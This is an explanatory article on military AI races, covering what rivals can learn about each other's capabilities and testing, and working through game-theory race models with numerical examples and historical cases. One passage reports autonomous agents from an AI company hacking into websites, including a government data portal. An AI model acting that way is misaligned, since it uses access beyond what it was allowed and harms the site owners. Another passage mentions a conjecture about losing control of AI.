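# Transparency about rival capabilities and testing practices in military AI races

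## What can rival states know about each other's military AI, and why does it matter for safety?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, steer drones, sort intelligence and attack or defend computer networks. The United States, China and other powers compete in this field, and each wants to know how advanced the others are. How carefully a rival tests its systems before relying on them gets less attention, though it may matter as much. A poorly tested weapon can harm the state that fields it, the intended enemy and uninvolved countries. Arms control has long involved similar questions about what rivals should let each other learn. Since 2013, researchers have also used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to study what states should let each other learn about their AI capabilities and testing.

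### What counts as military AI

The best-known kind of military AI is the autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines this as any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once an operator has switched it on, even if a supervisor can step in and stop it. Under the directive, a missile that homes in on a target its operator picked is only semi-autonomous. According to the US Congressional Research Service, international forums have no agreed definition, so two governments can use the same term for different machines.

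Decision-support software makes recommendations while a person decides. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced new decision-support tools for battle management and targeting, Bloomberg reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon described them as a network of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Cyber agents look for weaknesses in computer networks and exploit or repair them. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not itself a weapon, which leaves out much decision-support software.

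### What testing involves

A state's testing practices, which specialists also call assurance practices, are everything it does to test, evaluate and approve an AI system before and after fielding it. The American directive is a convenient example because it lists the steps in order.

Developmental tests check the system against its design requirements while engineers are still building it. Operational tests come later, under conditions as close to war as the testers can manage, including an enemy who adapts and tries to fool the system. In both, testers must look for emergent behaviour, meaning things the system does that no designer intended. Apart from some defensive, supervised and non-lethal types, a new autonomous weapon then needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. Among other things, they verify that the weapon will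 break off an attack or request operator input if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended. After fielding, the armed service that owns the weapon must monitor for changes in the weapon's design or operating environment that call for more tests. It must also retest the software after updates, in case a change has weakened a safety feature.

The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Officials therefore have to judge how much testing is enough, and the steady urgency of an arms race can influence that judgement.

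### Disasters and the price of safety

In the formal models, a "disaster" is an outcome that is equally bad for every competitor, including the winner, so the word has a narrower meaning than "failure". *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first of these models. Each competitor picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The winner of the race succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A competitor whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the competitor does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies this set-up to two states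 and a new military technology, and keeps the assumption that a disaster harms all states equally.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is about harms that spread beyond the initial failure, such as a crisis that escalates by accident. A drone that fires on the wrong truck has failed, but it has not caused a disaster in this sense. Suppose instead that an AI adviser reads intelligence data, wrongly concludes that a neighbour is about to attack, and recommends striking first. If the government follows the advice, it starts a war that neither country had planned. Cold War early-warning systems more than once reported attacks that were not happening, so a similar error is plausible.

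In the models, states run such a risk because of an assumed safety-performance trade-off, in which effort or time spent on safety lowers a state's chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a competitor's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

An invented example illustrates the incentive to cut safety. State A has a capability of 1.0, state B has 0.9, and both choose a safety level of 0.8. A wins with a score (capability minus safety) of 0.2 to B's 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If B alone cuts its safety to 0.65, its score rises to 0.25 and it wins, with a 35 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, this cut increases B's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.65, even though it makes the race more dangerous for both. A can respond by cutting its own safety to just under 0.75, B can cut again, and so on. With no enmity, B would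 keep its safety at 0.8, because the cut would lower its expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.65.

During the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, he urged the government to delay for more calculations. The project team showed that ignition was improbable, though some worry lasted until after the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb.

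The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to Bloomberg, which saw the text, the doctrine names adversaries' advances in AI as one reason US forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems. The passage is about the future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Still, the passage presents a rival's progress as a reason to loosen human control.

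*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support too. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily than players who were ahead, and players also reacted to their opponent's last move. Defence ministries have lawyers, budgets and test ranges that players in a game do not, but the result suggests that position in the race matters as well as appetite for risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a much stronger but conjectural prediction that officials might one day accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

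The trade-off between safety and capability is open to dispute. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone for safety loses ground. The argument that competition then drives safety down to a minimum holds only if safety work slows the growth of capability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the broader belief that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure, calling it an unsupported assumption. Testing also has military value, because an army that skips operational tests does not know whether its weapon works. Up to a point, testing is therefore part of performance, and the trade-off begins only after that point, when another six months of trials would mean fielding the weapon six months later than the enemy.

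### Capability, testing and conduct

A state might want to learn any of three things about a rival's military AI. Capability information covers how advanced the AI is, such as whether the rival's drones can find a ship when their satellite signal is jammed. Information about testing practices covers whether anyone tested those drones against decoys, who approved them, and what happens after a software update. Information about current conduct covers what the rival is doing now, such as speeding up development, pausing it, or putting a system into service.

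Knowing a rival's AI capabilities, its testing rules or its actual practice does not reveal the other two. The state with the most advanced systems may test them least carefully. A state with excellent written rules may be waiving them, and a state that pauses a programme keeps the capabilities it already has.

Formal models of AI races simplify what rivals can know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues, and later Emery-Xu and colleagues, compare cases in which competitors know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In all three cases, competitors can't observe a rival's safety level, so each works out what a rational opponent would choose and acts on that. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that the model could be refined by adding uncertainty about safety levels. A real government can't deduce another country's testing and procurement practices from a formula,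 and it can easily guess wrong about them.

### Why software is hard to watch

Outsiders can see and count missiles and ships. Silos show up on satellite images, destroyers take years to build, and radar operators can estimate a missile's range from its trajectory in a flight test. Even so, intelligence from spies and satellites contained many errors.

Rival states can learn much less about each other's code than about their hardware. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already run fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in service. A foreign engineer who took one apart would find the same motors and sensors whether or not its owners let it run fully autonomously. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence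 from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, much of what matters is spread across sensors, data links and computers, so no single photograph can show it.

Software updates also limit what rivals can know about each other's military AI. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that an AI weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly, so that its owners can correct bad behaviour when they find it. This is a sensible safety rule, but it also means that a fleet of drones can behave differently from one day to the next. Anything a rival learned by watching the fleet, or even by inspecting it, may be out of date after one upload. For the same reason, the Pentagon's own approval of a weapon lapses if the algorithms change substantially, and officials have to review it again. The directive itself is also subject to change. The White House's *National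 Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year from then on.

A foreign observer at a parade can see that the drones exist, but not whether a person was steering them. Reliability is even harder to observe because measuring it takes many trials. A system that fails one time in five will pass a single public demonstration 80 per cent of the time, and five in a row about a third of the time. Sales brochures are not much help either. Just Security warns that contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win the contract.

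A state's testing is even harder for rivals to observe than its capabilities. The directive requires testers to use automated tools such as modelling and simulation whenever feasible, so they do much of the work indoors on computers. From outside, rivals cannot distinguish a thorough programme of simulated trials from no programme.

Conduct can be hard to follow, though it might seem the easiest of the three because a state that fields a weapon eventually has to put it somewhere. Switching a deployed system to a more autonomous mode requires no convoy or ship movement that a rival could observe. In cyberspace, it can be hard to tell whether a state is acting at all. OpenAI, the American AI company, has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report of November 2026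 in The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a similar breach of sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by agents was not a deliberate attack.

### Is it better to know?

Besides the technical difficulty, there is disagreement about whether knowing more about a rival is good. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that "we'd be better off not knowing", because in their model the danger tends to increase as competitors know more about one another's capabilities and their own.

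Arms control has mostly assumed that a government that knows little about its rival will fear the worst and arm against it. Inspections, advance notice of missile tests and crisis hotlines all rest on this assumption. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in formal models of older kinds of arms race, where states build more of the weapons they already have, better information about a rival's capabilities usually lowers the risk. The history of the atomic bomb also supports this view, since Albert Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing to support its development had he known that the Germans would fail.

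Governments are now acting on the older belief. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and ahead of a summit in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Armstrong and colleagues themselves acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, and so make agreements harder to reach where competitors need them.

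## Why did the first model find that knowing more makes a race more dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 report, published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, models "development teams" racing to build the first true AI, which it assumes will be powerful enough to transform the world. They add that the model can apply to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage. Military AI fits that description only partly. If two armies are both developing software that recognises targets, both will probably field it, and the army that finishes second has not lost everything. The model is still worth examining because Emery-Xu and colleagues built their model of races between states on it, and because the abstract's wording of its best-known result does not match the paper's formulas.

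### The race

The full model has *n* teams. Each draws its capability at random from 0 to a maximum of μ (mu), with every value equally likely, and then picks its safety level *s*. As before, the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*. The losers' safety has no effect.

μ determines whether a weak team can catch up by being careless. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, whatever μ is. If μ is 4, one team can be ahead of another by as much as 4, and a weak team usually can't close the gap by dropping precautions. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team with no precautions beats the strongest possible team with full precautions.

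Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. If two teams are equally careful, winning is worth *s* to either and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning is worth *es* more. This difference comes up repeatedly in the calculation. A team considering cutting its safety weighs it against the extra risk it would run in races it would have won anyway.

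### When nobody knows any capability

Here no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This changes the result only if its best rival was ahead by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/μ. The benefit of the cut is therefore *es* × ε/μ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of races that the team would have won without the cut, or ε/*n*. In equilibrium the two are equal:

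*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ/(*en*) comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

### When each team knows only its own capability

Now each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. The calculation is easiest with two teams. Suppose each sets its safety at a fixed fraction *k* of its capability, so the stronger team is more careful. The stronger team then always wins, so a team with capability *x* wins with probability *x*/μ, the chance that its rival drew a lower capability.

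If this team lowers its safety by ε, it moves ahead of some slightly stronger rivals. It passes more of them than one might expect, because stronger rivals also give up more of their score for safety, which squeezes the scores together. A cut of ε is enough to beat any rival that is stronger by up to ε/(1 − *k*), and the chance of facing such a rival is ε/[(1 − *k*)μ]. The prize for winning is *es*, which is now *ekx*. The cost of the cut is ε in the *x*/μ of races that the team was going to win anyway. Setting benefit equal to cost and cancelling ε, μ and *x* leaves

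*ek*/(1 − *k*) = 1, so *k* = 1/(1 + *e*).

With *n* teams, each team has *n* − 1 rivals to pass instead of one, so *e*(*n* − 1) replaces *e*. This gives the paper's general formula, *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

### When every team knows every capability

If all capabilities are public, the only thing that matters is the leader's lead over the runner-up, written Δ (delta). Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up has to make up the whole gap by being less careful, so it must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the runner-up. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up is indifferent between them when

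*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader settles at a safety level of Δ/*e* because the runner-up would undercut it if it were any more careful, and being any less careful would add unnecessary risk. If its lead is at least as large as *e*, it chooses full safety.

The runner-up's choice keeps the leader from choosing more safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who recover this case as a limit of their own model, calculate that the runner-up chooses (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, which is exactly Δ less than the leader's safety. The two scores are then level and the leader wins the tie, but it would lose if it took any more care.

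In the invented race, state A has a capability of 1.0 and state B has 0.9. Enmity is 0.5, and both states start with a safety level of 0.8. A's lead is 0.1, so in equilibrium A's safety level falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and B's falls to 0.1. B stops there because its payoff is 0.1 (half of A's 0.2) if it lets A win, and no more than 0.1 if it undercuts A again. By then the chance of disaster has risen from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

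To find the overall risk in each case, Armstrong and colleagues average the winner's risk over all the capabilities that the teams might draw.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ is below *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Own capability only | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if μ is below *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
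| All capabilities | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ is below *e*; otherwise the same plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |

### The numbers for two teams

The paper shows its results as graphs. The figures below are arithmetic from its formulas, for two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
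| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The top row is easy to check by hand. With no information, safety is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. With private information, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The higher of two randomly drawn capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 1.33, so the winner's safety averages 0.67 and the risk is 33 per cent.

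With public information, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 1.5 is therefore no safer than a team with a lead of 1. Without that limit, average safety would equal the average lead, which is also 0.67, and the risk would be the same. The limit lowers average safety to 0.58 and raises the risk to 42 per cent.

In the bottom row, no lead is large enough to leave a surplus. With private information, the higher of two draws between 0 and 0.5 averages 0.33, and dividing by 1.5 gives an average safety of 0.22, a risk of 78 per cent. With public information, the lead averages 0.17, and dividing by 0.5 gives an average safety of 0.33, a risk of 67 per cent. The race is very dangerous either way, but here the teams are better off knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own.

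### Why weak winners and close races matter

When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team has little reason to take risks. It will probably win anyway, so cutting safety mostly endangers its own victories. A weak team rarely wins, so it has little to lose by being reckless, and the few extra wins are worth the risk. The winner is therefore dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if every other team is even weaker.

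When teams know each other's capabilities, even two excellent teams will cut their safety to almost nothing if they are nearly level, because each can see that a small cut would decide the race.

Two invented races, both with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 4, show how much knowing a rival's capability can change the risk. In the first, the teams draw capabilities of 3.6 and 3.5. If each knows only its own capability, both feel strong and choose full safety, so there is no risk. If each also knows the other's, the leader sees a lead of 0.1 and chooses a safety of 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. In the second race, the teams draw 1.2 and 0.1. With private information, the winner knows that it is weak but not that its rival is much weaker, so it chooses a safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. With public information, it sees a lead of 1.1 and chooses full safety.

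Public information makes some races safer and others more dangerous, and the average depends on which kind is more common. With an enmity of 1, private information is risky only if both teams draw less than 2. That happens in 25 per cent of races when μ is 4 and in 6 per cent when μ is 8. Public information is risky whenever the gap is less than 1, which happens in 44 per cent of races when μ is 4 and in 23 per cent when μ is 8. Armstrong and colleagues give the general rule for n teams that, as μ grows, the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ with private information but only to 1/μ with public information.

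When μ is small, nearly every team is weak, so private information loses its advantage. In the bottom row of the table above, a team would need a capability of 1.5 to choose full safety, but the maximum is 0.5.

### Is more information always worse?

According to the abstract of the report by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The journal version's abstract has the same sentence and adds only a closing remark about what would follow "should these results persist in more realistic models". Anyone who reads only the abstracts will conclude that each extra piece of knowledge makes the race worse.

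Armstrong and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper, where they find that no information is always safest, but that either private or public information can be the more dangerous of the other two cases. At low μ and low enmity, public information can be safer than private. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) correctly summarize the results when they reuse the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, saying that no information is safest, private information is safer than public in many cases, and public is safer than private if enmity is low enough.

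The formulas show that, for any number of teams, public information is safer than private whenever μ is below enmity (*e*) and *e* is below 1. The advantage can be tiny: with two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.9, the risk is 67 per cent with public information and 68 per cent with private. When enmity is lower, public information stays safer up to a higher μ, about 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5 and about 2.17 at 0.25. At an enmity of 1, public information is never safer, though the two are equally risky as long as μ is no more than 1.

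At an enmity of 0.5, openness and secrecy are equally dangerous when the risk is 27 per cent. Openness helps in races more dangerous than that, so at moderate enmity the model can be used to argue for secrecy only in safer races.

Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could do much to control information, which is only one of the factors that affect the risk. Raising μ lowers the risk in all three cases, so they suggest steering research towards approaches where cutting corners gains little. Lowering enmity also reduces the risk in all three. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are unknown or public, but with private information it can make the race more or less dangerous. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. At a μ of 6, it lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, because five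 teams are unlikely to all be weak.

### Not knowing your own strength

The model's race is safest when teams know nothing about their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defend this odd assumption in a footnote. They argue that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources and knowledge they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work, so they were "effectively ignorant of their own AI-building capabilities". Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower bound on what states know, because a real state probably has at least some idea of how to build a new technology.

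An army that tests thoroughly learns its own capability, so it could remain ignorant only if it stopped testing. The model leaves out this conflict because it treats safety and knowledge of one's own capability as separate. In practice, a careful state can't be in the no-information case, at least for systems close to service. That leaves the private and public information cases, and in the model neither is safer in general.

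### One choice, made once

All teams in the model choose their safety levels once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the same result could arise gradually, if each team cut its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. They mention in a footnote that the model could use a dynamic process instead of jumping straight to the equilibrium.

Real programmes run for years, and states change course when they learn something. Development over several stages lets teams wait, which they can't do in this model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. They find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Such a laggard has to know roughly where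 it stands, so knowing a rival's capability could do some good in this setting.

Private information can also become public after a delay. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of AI companies, capabilities start out internal and become visible to others only after a deployment lag, so rivals know each other's capabilities as they were some time ago. None of the three cases from 2013 describes this, but it is probably close to what one military knows about another, since foreign observers tend to see a system when it enters service rather than during development. The paper contrasts its approach with research-race models from the 1980s, in which firms observe and respond to each other's progress. In those models, laggards may leap ahead or become discouraged, but research does not create a disaster that everyone shares.

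*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) still uses a single choice. In its model, two countries decide whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or to agree on a moratorium. The chance of losing control depends only on the winner's safety level. The paper leaves each country's uncertainty about whether it is ahead or behind for future work.

### Guessing a rival's safety correctly

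Teams in the model never see a rival's safety level, but they always deduce it correctly. A government can guess wrong, and its mistake can do serious harm.

Suppose states A and B again have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9. A decides for its own reasons to keep its safety at 0.8, but B assumes that A has cut its safety to 0.2, as the model predicts. B then sets its own safety at just under 0.1 and wins easily, with a chance of disaster of slightly more than 90 per cent. If B had known A's safety level, it could have won with its own safety just under 0.7 and a risk of about 30 per cent. B knew A's capability exactly but misjudged its caution. The model's three information cases don't include knowledge of a rival's caution, so its warning about information can't settle whether states should see how their rivals test.

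### Secrecy and trust

Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams share more when μ and enmity are low, and keep what they know secret when either is higher. They also recommend reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technologies and discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Most of these things are hard to do while hiding one's capabilities, and they concede in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with trust. In the model, enmity is a fixed number that secrecy can't change.

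For two teams with a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas give a risk of 33 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public information. But if transparency also reduced enmity to below about 0.76, the open race would be safer. At a μ of 4, enmity would have to fall much further, to about 0.34. Nobody knows whether transparency would reduce enmity between real military rivals, or by how much. The case for secrecy depends on assuming that the effect is small.

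*AI race*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, raises the concern that teams might adopt a culture of secrecy if they learn of the model's finding that having no information is safer. That secrecy could hinder trust between them. The effect would be worse if they learned the result from the abstract, without the qualifications.

Bova and colleagues give another reason to be cautious, using the same model. They study a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to give away a set share of any enormous profits. Such a promise narrows the difference between winning and losing, so, like lower enmity, it makes the leader more careful. They find that companies are often more willing to join once they know everyone's capabilities, although the pattern can reverse when enmity is high or there are many competitors. A leader that can see a rival close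 behind knows how dangerous the race has become, and has more to gain from a promise that makes it safer. States have no obvious equivalent of giving the winnings to charity, and a promise to share a military technology with a rival is much harder to keep. But the result shows that public information can make it easier to agree on rules for a race, even though it makes an unregulated race more dangerous in many cases.

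### A race without luck

Public information is dangerous in this model mainly because the model assumes that the highest score always wins. A team that is behind by 0.01 can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up slightly more than 0.01 of safety. Both teams know that no other use of effort in the model has such a return. When two teams have equal capabilities, the formula Δ/*e* gives a safety level of zero, and disaster is certain.

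Two states with equally good programmes seem unlikely to abandon every precaution because of this. Neither could measure its own programme precisely, let alone its rival's, and research results depend partly on chance, so being slightly less careful would only slightly improve a programme's odds. Emery-Xu and colleagues call certain victory a "strong assumption", and they keep the rest of the two-team model but let luck affect who wins.

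## When does knowing a rival's capability reduce risk instead?

Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer when the gap turns out to be large, or when a small advantage does little to decide who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024) reach this result by modeling a race between two states in which luck affects the outcome. They find that public information about capability is more dangerous than private information only if the race is highly decisive, so that a slightly better score almost guarantees victory.

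### Adding luck

As before, each state has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, and its score is capability minus safety. The score now only changes the odds:

chance of winning = 1 / [1 + exp(−*m* × lead)]

The lead is the state's score minus its rival's, exp is the exponential function, and *m* is decisiveness. If *m* is 0, each side is equally likely to win. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 2, 65 per cent when it is 6, and more than 99 per cent when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the state with the higher score always wins.

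Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that luck belongs in the model because researchers make discoveries by recombining existing ideas, and the weaker team sometimes finds the right combination first. They expect *m* to be low when scientists have to search widely for something that works, and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one.

The effect on safety is easiest to see with two equally capable states that know they are equal. Suppose both choose safety *s*, so each wins half the time. A tiny cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by ε*m*/4. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, so the benefit is *es* × ε*m*/4. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the half of races that the state would have won anyway, or ε/2. In equilibrium the two are equal, so

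*s* = 2/(*em*), with a maximum of 1.

With enough luck in the race, equal states choose full safety, because the formula reaches 1 once enmity times decisiveness is 2 or less.

In the hypothetical race between state A (capability 1.0) and state B (capability 0.9), with an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 80 per cent when the state with the higher score always won. The figures below are calculated from the model for the same two states.

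| Decisiveness (*m*) | A's safety | B's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 75% |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80% |

In every row, both states know each other's capability exactly. Whether that knowledge is dangerous depends heavily on how much a small cut in safety improves a state's odds of winning the race.

### Far apart or close together

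As in the 2013 model, public information can lower risk or raise it. A leader that knows it is far ahead has little reason to take risks, but states that know they are nearly level cut safety to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the balance between these effects with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. On their graph, private information is more dangerous when *m* is below about 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. Arithmetic from the model gives these approximate risks:

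| Decisiveness (*m*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| 20 | 16% | 49% | 55% |
| No limit | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Around the crossing point, the two risks differ by only about one percentage point, so the exact value of 6 matters little. The order reverses because luck changes states' behaviour faster when they know each other's capabilities. When states know they are nearly level, each cuts safety because a small cut would change the result. If luck makes that less likely, most of the reason for cutting disappears. States with private information don't know whether their race is close. The average gap between two random capabilities is a third of μ, so a little luck usually leaves the same winner, and these states change their behaviour slowly.

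In the bottom row, where the higher score always wins, the risk is about 0.495 whether information is private or public, and the difference is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In this illustration, then, public information raises the risk when decisiveness is high but not unlimited. At an *m* of 20, a reckless laggard adds to the danger because it still wins some of the time, whereas it never wins when luck plays no part.

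That near-tie comes from the chosen values. At an enmity of 0.9, the two cases are equally dangerous in the limit when μ is very close to 1.44. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 3, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 15 per cent with private information and double that, 30 per cent, with public information. Both risks are lower than those in the table.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a general threshold for this limit, with public information riskier if μ is greater than [(*e* + 1)³ + *e*²]/(3*e*). The cube appears to be a mistake. The 2013 formulas give (*e* + 1)² instead, and that version holds only when μ is at least *e* + 1. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 2, the printed threshold is 2.84, so private information should be riskier, but the formulas give a risk of 30 per cent for private information and 38 per cent for public. The error does not affect the main result,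 but anyone who uses the printed threshold to advise on disclosure would get wrong answers.

Risk is still lowest when states know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, at any level of decisiveness, this case is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own capabilities.

### Does a distant laggard give up?

In the formulas, most of the change behind the first effect comes from the leader, and less comes from laggards giving up because they know they are far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues do conclude that public knowledge can stop weak laggards from cutting corners.

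With an enmity of 0.9 and an *m* of 6, two equal states each choose a safety level of 0.37, and the chance of disaster is 63 per cent. If one state is ahead by 1.2, the leader chooses full safety and the laggard chooses about 0.28. Although the laggard is slightly less careful than in an even race, the chance of disaster falls to 4 per cent because the leader wins about 95 per cent of the time.

Publicity makes the laggard a little more careful than secrecy would. With private information, a state with no capability chooses a safety level of about 0.22 in the same race. But a policy that counts on laggards becoming cautious once they see the gap relies on the smaller part of the effect. If a losing state's own tests can cause a disaster, its low safety level also adds to the risk, even when it has almost no chance of winning.

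*Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race over time and, according to the summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, finds that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A bitter enemy that sees itself far behind may therefore be more dangerous than one that believes it is close. Between very hostile states, publishing the size of the gap could be a mistake even if the gap is large.

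Sharing the technology itself would remove the gap between rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing AI companies that move from AI able to automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the coordinated pace even without the rule.

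Publishing findings is a much stronger form of openness than revealing how good a system is, because a rival that reads the findings can build the system. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals read what they publish. Armies would have even more reason to withhold their findings. Still, the result explains why Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest technology sharing or payments to keep weak laggards out of a race. Such an offer changes what a laggard gains by staying out, while a laggard given only information just learns its position in the race.

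### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical cases by what states knew and how far a laggard was behind a capable leader.

| What states knew | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the US-Soviet missile race |
| Public information | High risk: the Space Race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

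The Space Race fits the theory best. The United States at first underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower gave speed low priority in the American programme. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, showing everyone that the Soviets were ahead. Eisenhower then made the delayed Vanguard project a priority. An American satellite test failed that December, and the United States reached orbit in January 1958. The same country behaved differently before and after it learned about its rival, so this case is closer to a test of the theory than a comparison between different countries would be.

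South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, which began in 1971, produced its first bomb in 1979 and had built six by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far it had got and did not start programmes of their own in response. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, states such as Argentina and Brazil could see that they were far behind the nuclear powers and stayed out of a race they were technically able to enter. In the missile race, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and built missiles rapidly.

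These cases show the model can describe real events, but they are weak evidence that it is right. The paper gives one example for each combination and does not describe the search for cases or say whether others contradict the pattern. A proper test would need a list of technology races selected in advance, with separate measures of the gap, what each side knew, and the precautions each side dropped.

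The table also uses "risk" in different senses. For the missile race, it means a rapid build-up of weapons, although the article's introduction distinguishes races for new technology from competitions to build more of an existing one. For the Space Race, it means haste. The article does not show that American engineers skipped safety checks after Sputnik, and according to a footnote, this race was probably less dangerous than many others.

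Either of two other incentives could keep a country out of a nuclear race, even if it never considered the size of the gap. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty receive help with civilian nuclear power, and the article itself mentions the threat of strong international retaliation against states that try to build a bomb. South Africa's place in the "small gap" column is also odd, since it was not a close second to either superpower.

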